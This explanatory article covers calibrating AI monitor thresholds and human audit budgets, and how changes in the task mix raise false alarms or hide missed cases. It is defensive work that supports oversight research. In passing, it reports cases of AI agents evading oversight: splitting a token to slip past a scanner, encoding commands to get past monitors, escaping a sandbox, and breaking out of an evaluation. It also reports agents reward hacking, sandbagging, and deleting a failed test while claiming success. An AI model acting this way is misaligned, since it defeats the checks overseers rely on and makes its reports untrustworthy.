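# Resetting AI monitor thresholds and human audit budgets when the mix of tasks changes

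## How a suspicion threshold and an audit budget work together

An AI monitor is a program that checks another AI system's work and picks out cases for a person to review. Developers need one because a system that writes code or makes purchases all day produces far more work than any team could read. The monitor gives each case a suspicion score, and every case that scores above a chosen threshold raises an alarm and goes to human reviewers. The audit budget is the number of cases those reviewers can examine in a given period. A lower threshold sends them more of the bad work, but it can also send them so much harmless work that the alarms exceed the budget.

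Some monitors are language models that score transcripts. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that run on the monitored model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The threshold arithmetic is the same for both.

### What the monitor scores and what the reviewer decides

A case can be a single prompt, a single action or a whole task. Detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) often score the prompt, while a guard on a shopping agent may score each payment. Scoring actions one at a time can miss a violation whose steps each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from the company's internal use of a new model. After a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model, the model split the token into two fragments,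 obfuscated them and rebuilt the token at runtime, so the scanner had no complete token to detect. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of steps in a task.

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per action or per task. Suppose a monitor wrongly alarms on 1% of harmless actions and a harmless task takes 20 actions. If the false alarms are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks will raise at least one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested monitors on agents recruited to leak. One monitor alarmed on 4.8% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused, but it alarmed at least once in 61% of those episodes. When the threshold was set to hold false alarms to about 5% of whole episodes, alarms came before the first leak in only about a third of the leaking episodes.

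Running several monitors together multiplies false alarms in the same way. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which measures fraud detection for agents that spend money, uses seven detectors. When each had its own threshold, set for a 10% false-alarm rate, together they sent 47% of cases to review, compared with 52% if they had been fully independent. The paper therefore fitted a single threshold to the combined score.

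The reviewer opens the case and decides whether it is actually bad, which can be hard. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents handle new clients. The reviewer has to tell a defensible judgement call from a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen also point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones among the false positives. A team can therefore use an audit budget of 110 cases well only if its reviewers understand those cases and work at a pace that lets them stay alert. The reviewer need not be a dedicated auditor. In OpenAI's system for long-running models, the monitor can pause a session, and the user, who presumably wants the task finished, then decides whether to let it continue.

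### The rates, with a worked example

Take an imaginary system that does 10,000 coding tasks a day, 10 of them bad. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 0.1%. A monitor gives each task one score. At the current threshold, 1% of the harmless tasks raise an alarm, and this share is the false-positive rate. Of the bad tasks, 70% raise an alarm, and this share is the detection rate (other names are true-positive rate and recall). An average day comes out like this:

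| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless tasks | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All tasks | about 107 | about 9,893 | 10,000 |

The team can review 110 cases a day, enough to cover all 107 alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be bad cases, is 7 in 107, or about 6.5%. Reviewers therefore open roughly 15 cases for every bad one they find, compared with about 1,000 if they picked tasks by chance. The team can find the three bad tasks that raised no alarm only through random audits, in which people review cases drawn by chance, whether or not they raised an alarm.

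In general, with N cases, a base rate p, a false-positive rate f and a detection rate d, the expected number of alarms is

alarms = N × [(1 − p) × f + p × d]

The bracketed term is the alarm rate, the share of all cases that score above the threshold. Here it is 1.07%, and nearly all of it comes from harmless tasks. Setting the left side to the audit budget of 110 and solving for f gives 1.03%, the highest false-positive rate the budget allows. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the same approach to choosing a threshold, in which review capacity determines the false-positive rate and no one starts from a precision target. It cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which only 2% of trajectories could go to expensive human review.

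The gap between 1.00% and 1.03% leaves little slack. The team gets an average of 107 alarms a day, but if tasks are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10, so it will exceed 110 on over a third of days even when nothing has changed. The team can cope with this if the backlog clears on quieter days, but a lasting rise in alarms would make the backlog keep growing.

A monitor's false-positive rate depends on its threshold and on the harmless cases it scores. Each type of task has a benign profile, the distribution of suspicion scores over its harmless cases, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of that distribution above the threshold. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate on one set of harmless cases can therefore have a different rate on another, even if the monitor and threshold stay the same.

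*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested this on jailbreak detectors. It set thresholds using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection, with a target of 5% false positives. On other Dolly prompts, the false positive rate for Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On real users' prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because real prompts tend to score higher than Dolly prompts. Chance error from a sample of 200 would not push nearly every result in the same direction.

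The detection rate is just as specific to the setting where it was measured, since it depends on which bad cases turn up there. When the same researchers reset the thresholds on real prompts, the false-positive rate moved back towards 5%, but detection held up for only some families of attack.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 1 of the 10,000 coding tasks were bad, with f and d unchanged, precision would fall from 6.5% to 0.7%. Reviewers would probably think the monitor was broken, even though it would be exactly as good at telling harmless tasks from bad ones.

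### Choosing the first threshold

The usual method sets the threshold using only cases the team knows to be harmless, called the calibration set. The team scores these cases and sorts the scores. For a target false-positive rate a, the threshold is the (1 − a) quantile, the score that a share 1 − a of the harmless cases do not exceed. With 1,000 harmless coding tasks and a target of 1%, this is the 990th-lowest score, and ten tasks score above it if there are no ties.

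*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a detector for groups of agents that scout a target together while each looks harmless alone, uses a slightly more careful version. Its calibration set is 299 harmless streams of web requests, and each stream counts once, with its highest score. The threshold is the score at rank k, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

With n = 299 and a = 0.01, k is 297, which corresponds to the third-highest score. The extra 1 stands for the next stream to arrive. If that stream is harmless and comes from the same source as the other 299, it is equally likely to land in any of 300 positions among them. Three of those positions are above the 297th score, so the stream has a 1% chance of scoring higher than that.

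The 1% rate depends on the cases coming from "the same source", so the paper does not claim it for production. That caution is justified, because in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false positives on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, produced 18.67% on the test cases. That paper puts the probability of an overshoot that large by chance at under 0.2%. Sample size also matters. A finite-sample guarantee, which accounts for random variation in the sample, needs a minimum number of harmless cases (59 for a 5% target in that paper).

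Working from harmless cases alone is practical because they are plentiful, while bad cases are rare and the next one may look unlike any before it. But the team learns nothing about the detection rate this way and has to measure it separately on known bad cases. The 70% in the coding example would have to come from such a test.

The cases do have to be known to be harmless, though. A quantile over all traffic is easier to get, but it doesn't control the false-positive rate. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026), which scores blockchain addresses for financial crime, sets its thresholds this way and warns that they fix the alarm rate. The false-positive rate stays unknown because the population contains an unknown number of criminals. For the coding system, flagging the top 1% of all tasks initially makes little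 difference, giving 100 alarms a day instead of 107. But if the team recomputed the quantile every day, it would get 100 alarms however many tasks were bad. That is convenient for planning shifts, but a surge in bad behaviour would not show up in the number of alarms.

Tied scores also limit the choice of threshold, because a monitor that uses only a few distinct scores allows only a few thresholds. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, if some share of harmless cases gets the maximum score, no threshold that flags anything can have a false-positive rate below that share. If 2% of the harmless coding tasks had received the top score, the team would have to choose between at least 200 alarms a day and none. Ties can also make a threshold flag far fewer cases than intended. On one blockchain in the address study, a threshold meant to flag about 13,000 addresses flagged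 281.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI runs an arrangement of this kind on the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 the company reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the agent saw and did, including the reasoning the agent wrote out before acting (its chain of thought). Cases of higher severity went to human review within 30 minutes, so the severity rating served as a score and a threshold. The behaviour found through this monitoring included commands encoded to get past monitors and attempts to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had not found sabotage or scheming.

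The system changed considerably after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitoring in stages for training runs, evaluations and other work with tools. Probes run on every token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The highest-priority alarms page staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false positive at this stage can therefore stop a training run as well as take up a reviewer's time. OpenAI put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

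By the end of October, OpenAI's monitoring had four layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, probes come first, then a language model that reviews recent activity, then an agent that investigates, and for sensitive work a further check against network logs before anyone alerts a person. A random 5% of the activity the probes clear also goes to the second layer, so a machine does this random audit. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts at the second layer. Each layer has its own threshold, and its budget is the capacity of the next layer.

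The budget for human review is tight even at OpenAI. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the same announcement, explains that false alarms prevent the company from keeping pages on around the clock for every workload. Only frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic wait for working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the claim of monitoring coverage to all internal deployments that use tools. Such claims need outside checking. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an October estimate by METR, an AI safety research group, that the monitoring system could have covered only 75% to 94% of what agents running on OpenAI models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 did inside the company.

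### What it means for the task mix to change

The task mix is the share of the workload that each type of task makes up. It changes most obviously when a new type of task appears. If staff start to use the coding system to administer servers, deleting files and handling credentials become normal parts of harmless work, and the calibration set contains nothing like them.

The shares of existing task types can also change. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions directly, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. An overall false-positive rate is an average across task types, weighted by their shares, so it can change even when the rate within each type doesn't.

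A new model may also do the same tasks differently. When OpenAI's earlier models hit a restriction in their sandbox (the closed environment they run in), they would stop and go back to the user. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July often kept trying. On one task, it spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox so that it could post its results to a public code repository, a step where earlier models had given up. Replacing the model can change both the base rate and the benign profiles, even though a log of task types would show no change. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists changing users, tasks and settings among the things that make it hard to compare models from monitoring data.

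## How a change in tasks breaks a threshold that used to work

A threshold stays where the team set it while the work changes. To find out which part of a change does the damage, calculate the alarms for each type of task separately and add them up. If type k makes up a share w_k of the workload and has its own base rate p_k, false-positive rate f_k and detection rate d_k, then

alarms = N × Σ w_k × [(1 − p_k) × f_k + p_k × d_k]

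where Σ means the sum over all task types. Each bracket is the alarm rate of one type. Moving a share s of the workload from one type to another therefore changes the overall alarm rate by s times the difference between their two alarm rates. If the two types happen to have the same alarm rate, the total stays put, however different the tasks are.

### The coding system takes on server administration

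Suppose staff start giving the imaginary coding system 4,000 system administration tasks a day, and coding falls to 6,000, so the total is still 10,000. Because the monitor was set up on code, it scores 6% of the harmless administration tasks above the old threshold. Bad cases are rarer than in coding, at 1 in 4,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate on the new tasks, so assume for now that it is still 70%.

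| | Tasks | Bad cases | False alarms | Bad cases that raise an alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 6 | about 60 | 4.2 | 6.5% |
| Administration | 4,000 | 1 | about 240 | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 7 | about 300 | 4.9 | 1.6% |

The blended false-positive rate is now 3% (60% of the work at 1%, plus 40% at 6%). Alarms rise from 107 a day to about 305, and precision falls from about 6.5% to 1.6%. Reviewers would have to open 62 alarms to find each bad case, up from 15.

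The team can't open every alarm, because its budget is still 110 audits. If it takes alarms in order of arrival, it opens 36% of them and finds about 1.8 of the 7 bad cases. Before the change, it found 7 of 10. The work is safer now because it contains fewer bad cases, but the team finds only a quarter as many as before. Of the 5.2 it misses, 2.1 never raised an alarm and 3.1 raised alarms that nobody opened.

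Keeping the unread alarms for later doesn't help, because the backlog grows by 195 a day. After ten days it holds about 1,950 alarms, or almost 18 days of work, and a new alarm at the back of the queue waits that long.

Far fewer than 4,000 tasks can cause trouble. An administration task produces about 0.06 alarms on average, compared with about 0.01 for the coding task it replaces, so each replacement adds about 0.05 alarms. The team had roughly three reviews a day to spare, so about 60 administration tasks, 0.6% of the workload, are enough to use them up.

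The coding alarms still have a precision of 6.5%, but they are hard to find among the administration alarms, which make up nearly four fifths of the queue. A team that logs the task type could allocate its 110 reviews much better than by taking alarms in order of arrival.

### Four changes, taken one at a time

The administration tasks differ from the coding tasks in more than one way, and the total of 305 doesn't show which difference matters. The next table returns to the original day and changes one quantity per row.

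For the change in shares, suppose the original 10,000 coding tasks were 9,000 routine edits with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 1,000 changes to build scripts with a rate of 5.5%, which average out to 1%. The number of build-script changes then grows to 3,000. In the other rows, 4,000 of the original tasks change as described and the remaining 6,000 stay the same.

| The only change | Alarms a day | Bad cases that raise an alarm | Precision |
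|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 7 of 10 | 6.5% |
| Shares: build scripts go from 10% to 30% of tasks | 207 | 7 of 10 | 3.4% |
| Benign profile: false-positive rate rises to 6% in 4,000 tasks | 307 | 7 of 10 | 2.3% |
| Base rate: falls to 1 in 4,000 in 4,000 tasks | 105 | 4.9 of 7 | 4.7% |
| Bad cases score lower: detection falls to 17.5% in 4,000 tasks | 105 | 4.9 of 10 | 4.7% |

A change in task shares or in the benign profile floods the queue, but the two need different fixes. When only the shares have changed, the team can calculate the new total from the rates it already measured for each type. When the benign profile has changed, the team has to score new harmless cases, because the old ones no longer represent the work. A new type of task involves both changes, since its share used to be zero and nobody has measured its rates.

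The last two rows are worrying because the team can't tell them apart. I chose 17.5% so that they would match in the number of alarms, the number of bad cases found and the precision, which is everything the team can see. In one row there are fewer bad cases, which is good news, and the monitor misses 2.1 of them, while in the other the detection rate is lower and it misses 5.1. When bad cases are rare, a change in the base rate barely moves the false-alarm term, (1 − p) × f. Nearly all of its effect comes through the product p × d, which a change in the detection rate also affects, so the team can't separate the two by looking at the alarms. The team would also be unlikely to notice the drop from 107 to 105 alarms, because the daily count varies randomly by about 10.

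The detection rate could plausibly fall even if scores on harmless cases stay the same. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research problems, includes tests of monitors on two kinds of misbehaviour. One is reward hacking, where an agent gets around the rules of a task to obtain a good score. The other is sandbagging, where it deliberately does worse than it could. Access to the agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because reward hacking shows up in the code an agent writes, while much sandbagging leaves no sign in the output. So detection could fall if new tasks bring more sandbagging, or run on a model whose reasoning the monitor can't read.

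Machine learning has its own names for these changes. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, set out a standard list, in which X stands for what a classifier sees and Y for the true label:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as likely to be bad as before.
- Prior probability shift: the base rate changes, while harmless cases still look the way they did, and so do bad ones. This is label shift.
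- Concept shift: the relationship between X and Y changes in both directions, while either the base rate or the mix of inputs stays the same.
- Other shifts: the relationship changes and nothing else stays fixed either.

A change only in the shares of task types is covariate shift if the team counts the task type as part of X. If the team looks only at the suspicion score, the same change can become one of the harder kinds of shift, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different on a routine edit than on a build script. This is a good reason to record task types. If the base rate stays the same, a new benign profile or a change in how bad cases score is concept shift. In the administration example, the base rate changes too, so it belongs in the last group.

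Heiser and colleagues describe a bank that trains a fraud detector on one type of credit card and then uses it on a new type. The new cards may have too few frauds to train another detector but enough data to estimate how common fraud is, and the bank can use that estimate to adjust the old detector's probabilities. If only the fraud rate has changed (pure label shift), Bayes' theorem gives the exact correction. Concept shift and the other shifts are generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between features and labels has changed in an unknown way, so a team facing them needs new labelled cases.

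### Rare bad cases make false alarms expensive

Precision in the example was low even before the tasks changed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why. The paper is about intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for break-ins, but it starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because 1% of the many healthy people far outnumber 99% of the few sick ones. People who forget how rare the disease is expect a much higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

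He then imagines a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. What false-positive rate would make the alarms worth reading?

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
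| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% barely changes precision, but a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate cuts it drastically. Axelsson concludes that a team should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions it expects to find. Here, even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 harmless events produces 50 false alarms for every intrusion.

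The same argument is easier to apply to a change of tasks in terms of odds:

odds that an alarm is bad = odds that a case is bad × (d / f)

In coding, the odds that a case is bad are 1 to 999 and d / f is 70, which gives the precision of 6.5%. In administration, the base rate is a quarter of that in coding and the false-positive rate is six times as high. Together, these changes divide the odds that a flagged case is bad by 24, and precision drops to 0.3%. Under label shift alone, it would have dropped to 1.7%.

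Reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously if precision falls too low. Axelsson thought no one would care about an alarm at 2% precision, and the example after the change is at 1.6%. This is the weakest part of his case, because he found no experiments on how people respond to intrusion alarms and relied on studies of plant control, such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested to him that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. The coding monitor failed that standard even before the change, when 93% of its alarms were false. A team whose whole job is to look through alarms may well tolerate more false ones than a plant operator would, but it can still open only a limited number of cases.

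*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when so many are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to Axelsson's argument and called for analysts to study false positives as deeply as true positives. That seems right for a new type of task. If most of the 240 false alarms from administration come from a handful of routine commands, the team can use that information.

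### When the new work scores low

A flooded queue at least tells the team that something is wrong. The opposite failure gives no such warning. Suppose the 4,000 new tasks go through a web console, which leaves short, bland records, and the monitor gives nearly all of them low scores. Only 0.1% of the harmless ones raise an alarm, but so do only 10% of the bad ones. Let the base rate be 1 in 1,000, the same as for coding. This is what the team sees:

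| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 107 | 69 |
| Alarms reviewed | all | all |
| Precision | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Bad cases found | 7 of 10 | 4.6 of 10 |

Every row except the last looks fine or better. There is no backlog, and reviewers have time for about 41 more reviews a day. They find fewer bad cases, but they can't see that there are 10 in total, so a manager could easily take the drop as a sign that the system is behaving better. If bad cases among the new tasks tripled from 4 a day to 12, the number of alarms would rise by less than one.

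The share of tasks without an alarm that are harmless isn't a useful measure either. Axelsson calculated that it stays close to 100% whatever the detection rate, and called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the example, the share was 99.97% before the change and is 99.95% after it. It would still be 99.9% with the monitor switched off.

Random audits can find the missed cases, but slowly. About 1 in 1,840 tasks without an alarm is bad, so if the team used its 41 spare reviews on a random sample of them, it would find a bad one roughly every six weeks.

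Tests of detectors can hide both failures if they vary the attacks but keep the harmless work the same. Axelsson noticed this in an evaluation that Lincoln Labs ran on a simulated network for DARPA, the US defence research agency. When the detectors met new kinds of attack, their detection rates fell sharply, but their false-positive rates did not rise to match. He suspected that this was because the background traffic was the same kind as in training, so the evaluation didn't test how the detectors would react to new harmless activity. He couldn't check, because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson also warned about commercial systems whose attack patterns would misfire on new but quite ordinary traffic. Much the same happens when a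 monitor set up on coding tasks is used on system administration.

### What a test of AI auditors means for rarer misbehaviour

The base-rate problem applies just as much to today's language models. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests of monitors on the MALT transcripts (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*). They used two of the models METR had tried, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, which refused the task. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR had reported 80% to 90% for the best monitors at the same false-positive rate.

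These are good results, though the sandbagging figure deserves some caution. METR looked for natural cases of sandbagging and found no clear ones, so it told a model to sabotage its tasks and then had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the reasoning. METR says the prompted examples are often obvious, so an agent that sandbagged without being told to might be harder to catch.

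How a review team should interpret these figures depends on how common the misbehaviour is. It is extremely common in MALT, where people reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found some misbehaviour in 1,676 (62%). That is useful for testing monitors, but METR warns that it isn't meaningful evidence of how often agents misbehave in general. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions from real work and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These behaviours differ somewhat from those in MALT, so 2% is only a rough guide.

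The table below shows precision with the false-positive rate held at 5%. The last column assumes perfect detection, the best any auditor could do.

| Base rate | Precision at 80% detection | Precision at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, as in the reviewed MALT transcripts | 96% | 97% |
| 2%, as in Zhang's coding sessions | 25% | 29% |
| 0.1%, as in the coding example | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.025%, as in the administration example | 0.4% | 0.5% |

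So the same auditor's flags go from being right nearly every time to being wrong more than 98% of the time. Better detection hardly helps. With 10,000 tasks a day, a 5% false-positive rate means about 500 false alarms, but the team can review only 110 cases. It would have to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate was close to 1%, and the auditors would then catch fewer bad cases than the headline figures suggest. METR says there is still significant room for improvement where a team can accept very few false positives.

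This table probably understates the problem, because it changes only the base rate. The 5% was measured on harmless runs of METR's own software and research tasks, and it would be different for harmless runs in another workload.

Similarly, Hall and Thompson don't think the models they tested can feasibly catch every case when missing one would be very serious. They are much more optimistic about using AI auditors to measure how common misbehaviour is on average. I think how well that works depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. At a base rate of 0.1%, an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 5.08% of cases, compared with 5.00% if there were no misbehaviour. If the false-positive rate on the new work were 5.1%, an estimate that still assumed 5% and used only the number of alarms would more than double, to about 0.23%.

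## What happened when thresholds were carried to new traffic

The sixfold rise in false positives on the server administration tasks was an assumption, but three studies from late 2026 measured how far the false positive rate moves when a monitor's threshold stays the same and the harmless cases change. Hospitals had a similar experience in 2020, with nurses in the role of reviewers.

### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

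*Beyond AUROC* has the broadest comparison, with five detectors on four open models of seven or eight billion parameters. As described earlier, the researchers set each threshold so that 5% of harmless Dolly prompts would raise an alarm, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. The detectors work in quite different ways:

- MTK follows a prompt through the model's layers and compares its path with those of known harmless and malicious prompts.
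- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients (the changes to the model's weights that training on it would cause) with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks in the activations for signs that the model is about to refuse.
- Windowed perplexity ignores the model's activations and measures how unusual the text is.

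The table gives the false-positive rates on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The target was 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
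| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's rates, from 11.6% to 27.2%, are 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed under 5%, but at the same threshold it caught less than 4% of the attacks.

A threshold estimated from 200 prompts will always be slightly off. The researchers calculated that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts had come from the same source, a false-positive rate above about 9% would occur only 5% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above 9%, and most of the results stay above the bound after correcting for the number of comparisons.

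Thresholds set on ToxicChat prompts did much better on other ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly thresholds did. MTK's false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%, though detection of some attacks got worse. But the ToxicChat thresholds came from about 1,000 prompts, five times as many as the Dolly ones, so sample size could have explained part of the gap. The researchers therefore cut the ToxicChat calibration set to the size of the Dolly set and tried MTK again. It still raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

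The results on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, were much the same. The linear probe flagged 15.2% to 25.6% of prompts labelled harmless, GradSafe 9.6% to 28.6%, windowed perplexity 15.6% to 16.6% and HiddenDetect 1.6% to 12.0%. The labels came from an automatic process, so some of these prompts may have been attacks that the detectors were right to flag. The rates barely changed when the researchers removed prompts with explicit jailbreak markers, but subtler attacks may have remained. A threshold set on either real-user collection worked better on the other than a threshold set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

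Dolly prompts score so low on MTK and the linear probe partly because 300 of the 800 harmless examples used to build these two monitors also came from Dolly. The researchers kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resemble them and so look especially harmless. A team can easily repeat this mistake by building a monitor and setting its threshold from the same collection of cases. The shared source can't be the whole explanation, though, because windowed perplexity uses no such examples and still exceeded the target on all four models.

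A change in the base rate can't have caused any of this, since the researchers calculated the rates from harmless prompts alone. Scores on harmless traffic rose overall, but the researchers didn't break the prompts down by type. Real users may ask for different things than the people who wrote Dolly, which would be a change in shares, or they may ask for the same things in messier language, which would be a change in the benign profile. The two changes need different fixes.

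These tests also used chatbot prompts, and results may differ on long agent transcripts. The results for HiddenDetect, and for GradSafe on models other than Llama-2, come from adapted versions of those detectors, so they are weak evidence about how the detectors rank.

### A 10% budget for false alarms on AgentDojo

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* studies a case closer to that of a team monitoring agents. Its experiment uses AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent falls for prompt injection, or instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. An agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool output containing a planted instruction. Before the agent takes its next step, a monitor scores the agent's activations to predict whether the agent will obey.

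The agent makes ten attempts at each case. A case counts as a false alarm if any attempt in which the agent behaved safely scores above the threshold. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 scores, one from the highest-scoring safe attempt at each calibration case.

All three monitors had thresholds intended to keep false alarms to 10%. On the test cases, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 (18.7%). A monitor that used only the visible text and another that combined text and activations each did so in 15 of 75 (20.0%).

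If the 75 test cases had come from the same source as the 100 calibration cases, each would have had a 5 in 101 chance of scoring above the fifth-highest calibration case and raising a false alarm. That is about 5%, or 3.7 false alarms in 75 cases. (The rest of the 10% is a safety margin, which the paper's certificate requires because 100 cases give only a rough estimate of the threshold.) The actual number was 14, nearly four times as many. Allowing for luck in both the calibration and the test cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms under this assumption is 0.17%.

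That is good evidence that the two sets differed, but weaker evidence of how much. With only 75 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the activation monitor's false-alarm rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, so the true rate could be barely over budget. The 0.17% figure also holds only if the cases are independent. Cases built on the same user task may well raise alarms together, which would make 14 false alarms less surprising. All three monitors ran on the same 75 cases, so their similar results are not three separate confirmations.

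The paper labels the test as having insufficient support because only 38 cases contained an unsafe attempt, and the plan required 40. This shortfall matters for the detection rates but has little bearing on the false alarms.

Other results in the paper suggest that the failure is fairly specific. With a stricter threshold, meant for a 5% budget, the activation monitor raised no false alarms in the same 75 cases. With only the first five attempts at each case counted and the thresholds reset to match, the text and combined monitors had false-positive rates of 12.1% and 10.6%, both close to the 10% budget. Activation monitors also stayed within a 10% budget on two other problems, with false-positive rates of 2.0% for recognising high-stakes requests and 8.7% for predicting whether a model would refuse a request. An old threshold doesn't always fail on new cases, but a team can't tell from the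 calibration data alone whether it will.

The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark and used the same agent and attack, but the user tasks differed, which may have been enough to raise the false alarm rate. AgentDojo groups its tasks into suites, such as one set in the messaging app Slack, and false alarms were uneven across them. At the stricter threshold, both of the text monitor's false alarms were in the Slack suite, giving a rate of 14.3% on harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% on all harmless cases. A larger share of Slack cases would raise the overall rate even if nothing changed within each suite, but the suites are too small to distinguish this effect from higher monitor scores within a suite. Each test case may also have contained more safe attempts, giving the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

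### The same four tasks in new wording

An experiment by Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, kept the types of task and their shares fixed, which makes it easier to see what changed. Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a classifier that guards email agents against planted instructions that copy themselves from one agent's reply into the next agent's input. DonkeyRail measures how much of a reply overlaps with the emails the agent retrieved. But replies also overlap heavily when users ask an agent to quote an email or reuse a template.

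Two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, each wrote 192 legitimate replies for calibration and 192 for testing. Each set had 48 ordinary acknowledgements, 48 quotations, 48 paraphrases and 48 replies that reused a template. Xiao set each model's threshold just above its fourth-highest calibration score, so at most three calibration replies could cause false alarms. None did for either model, so each model's four highest calibration scores must have been tied.

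For the test replies, Xiao wrote the requests from new templates and laid out the source emails in new formats. DonkeyRail then flagged 15 of Luna's 192 replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

A team that logged only the type of task would have seen the same mix before and after, because the benign profiles changed within the types. The cause was only a change in wording and layout. Xiao changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. In an earlier version, the calibration and test sets had different emails but shared their request templates, and the calibrated threshold gave no false alarms on the test replies.

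The clean calibration result deserves less weight than it seems to. Xiao set the threshold where it would produce almost no alarms, so their absence is weak evidence of the alarm rate on new work. The 192 replies also come from only 24 request templates, each used eight times, so the effective sample size for predicting results on new templates is closer to 24.

Bad luck could explain Luna's result but is very unlikely to explain Sol's. Luna's 15 false alarms could have come from just two of the 24 test templates. If calibration and test templates were interchangeable, the two highest-scoring templates of the 48 would both land in the test half about a quarter of the time. Sol's 69 false alarms must have come from at least nine templates, and under the same assumption, the chance that the nine highest-scoring templates would all land in the test half is less than one in a thousand.

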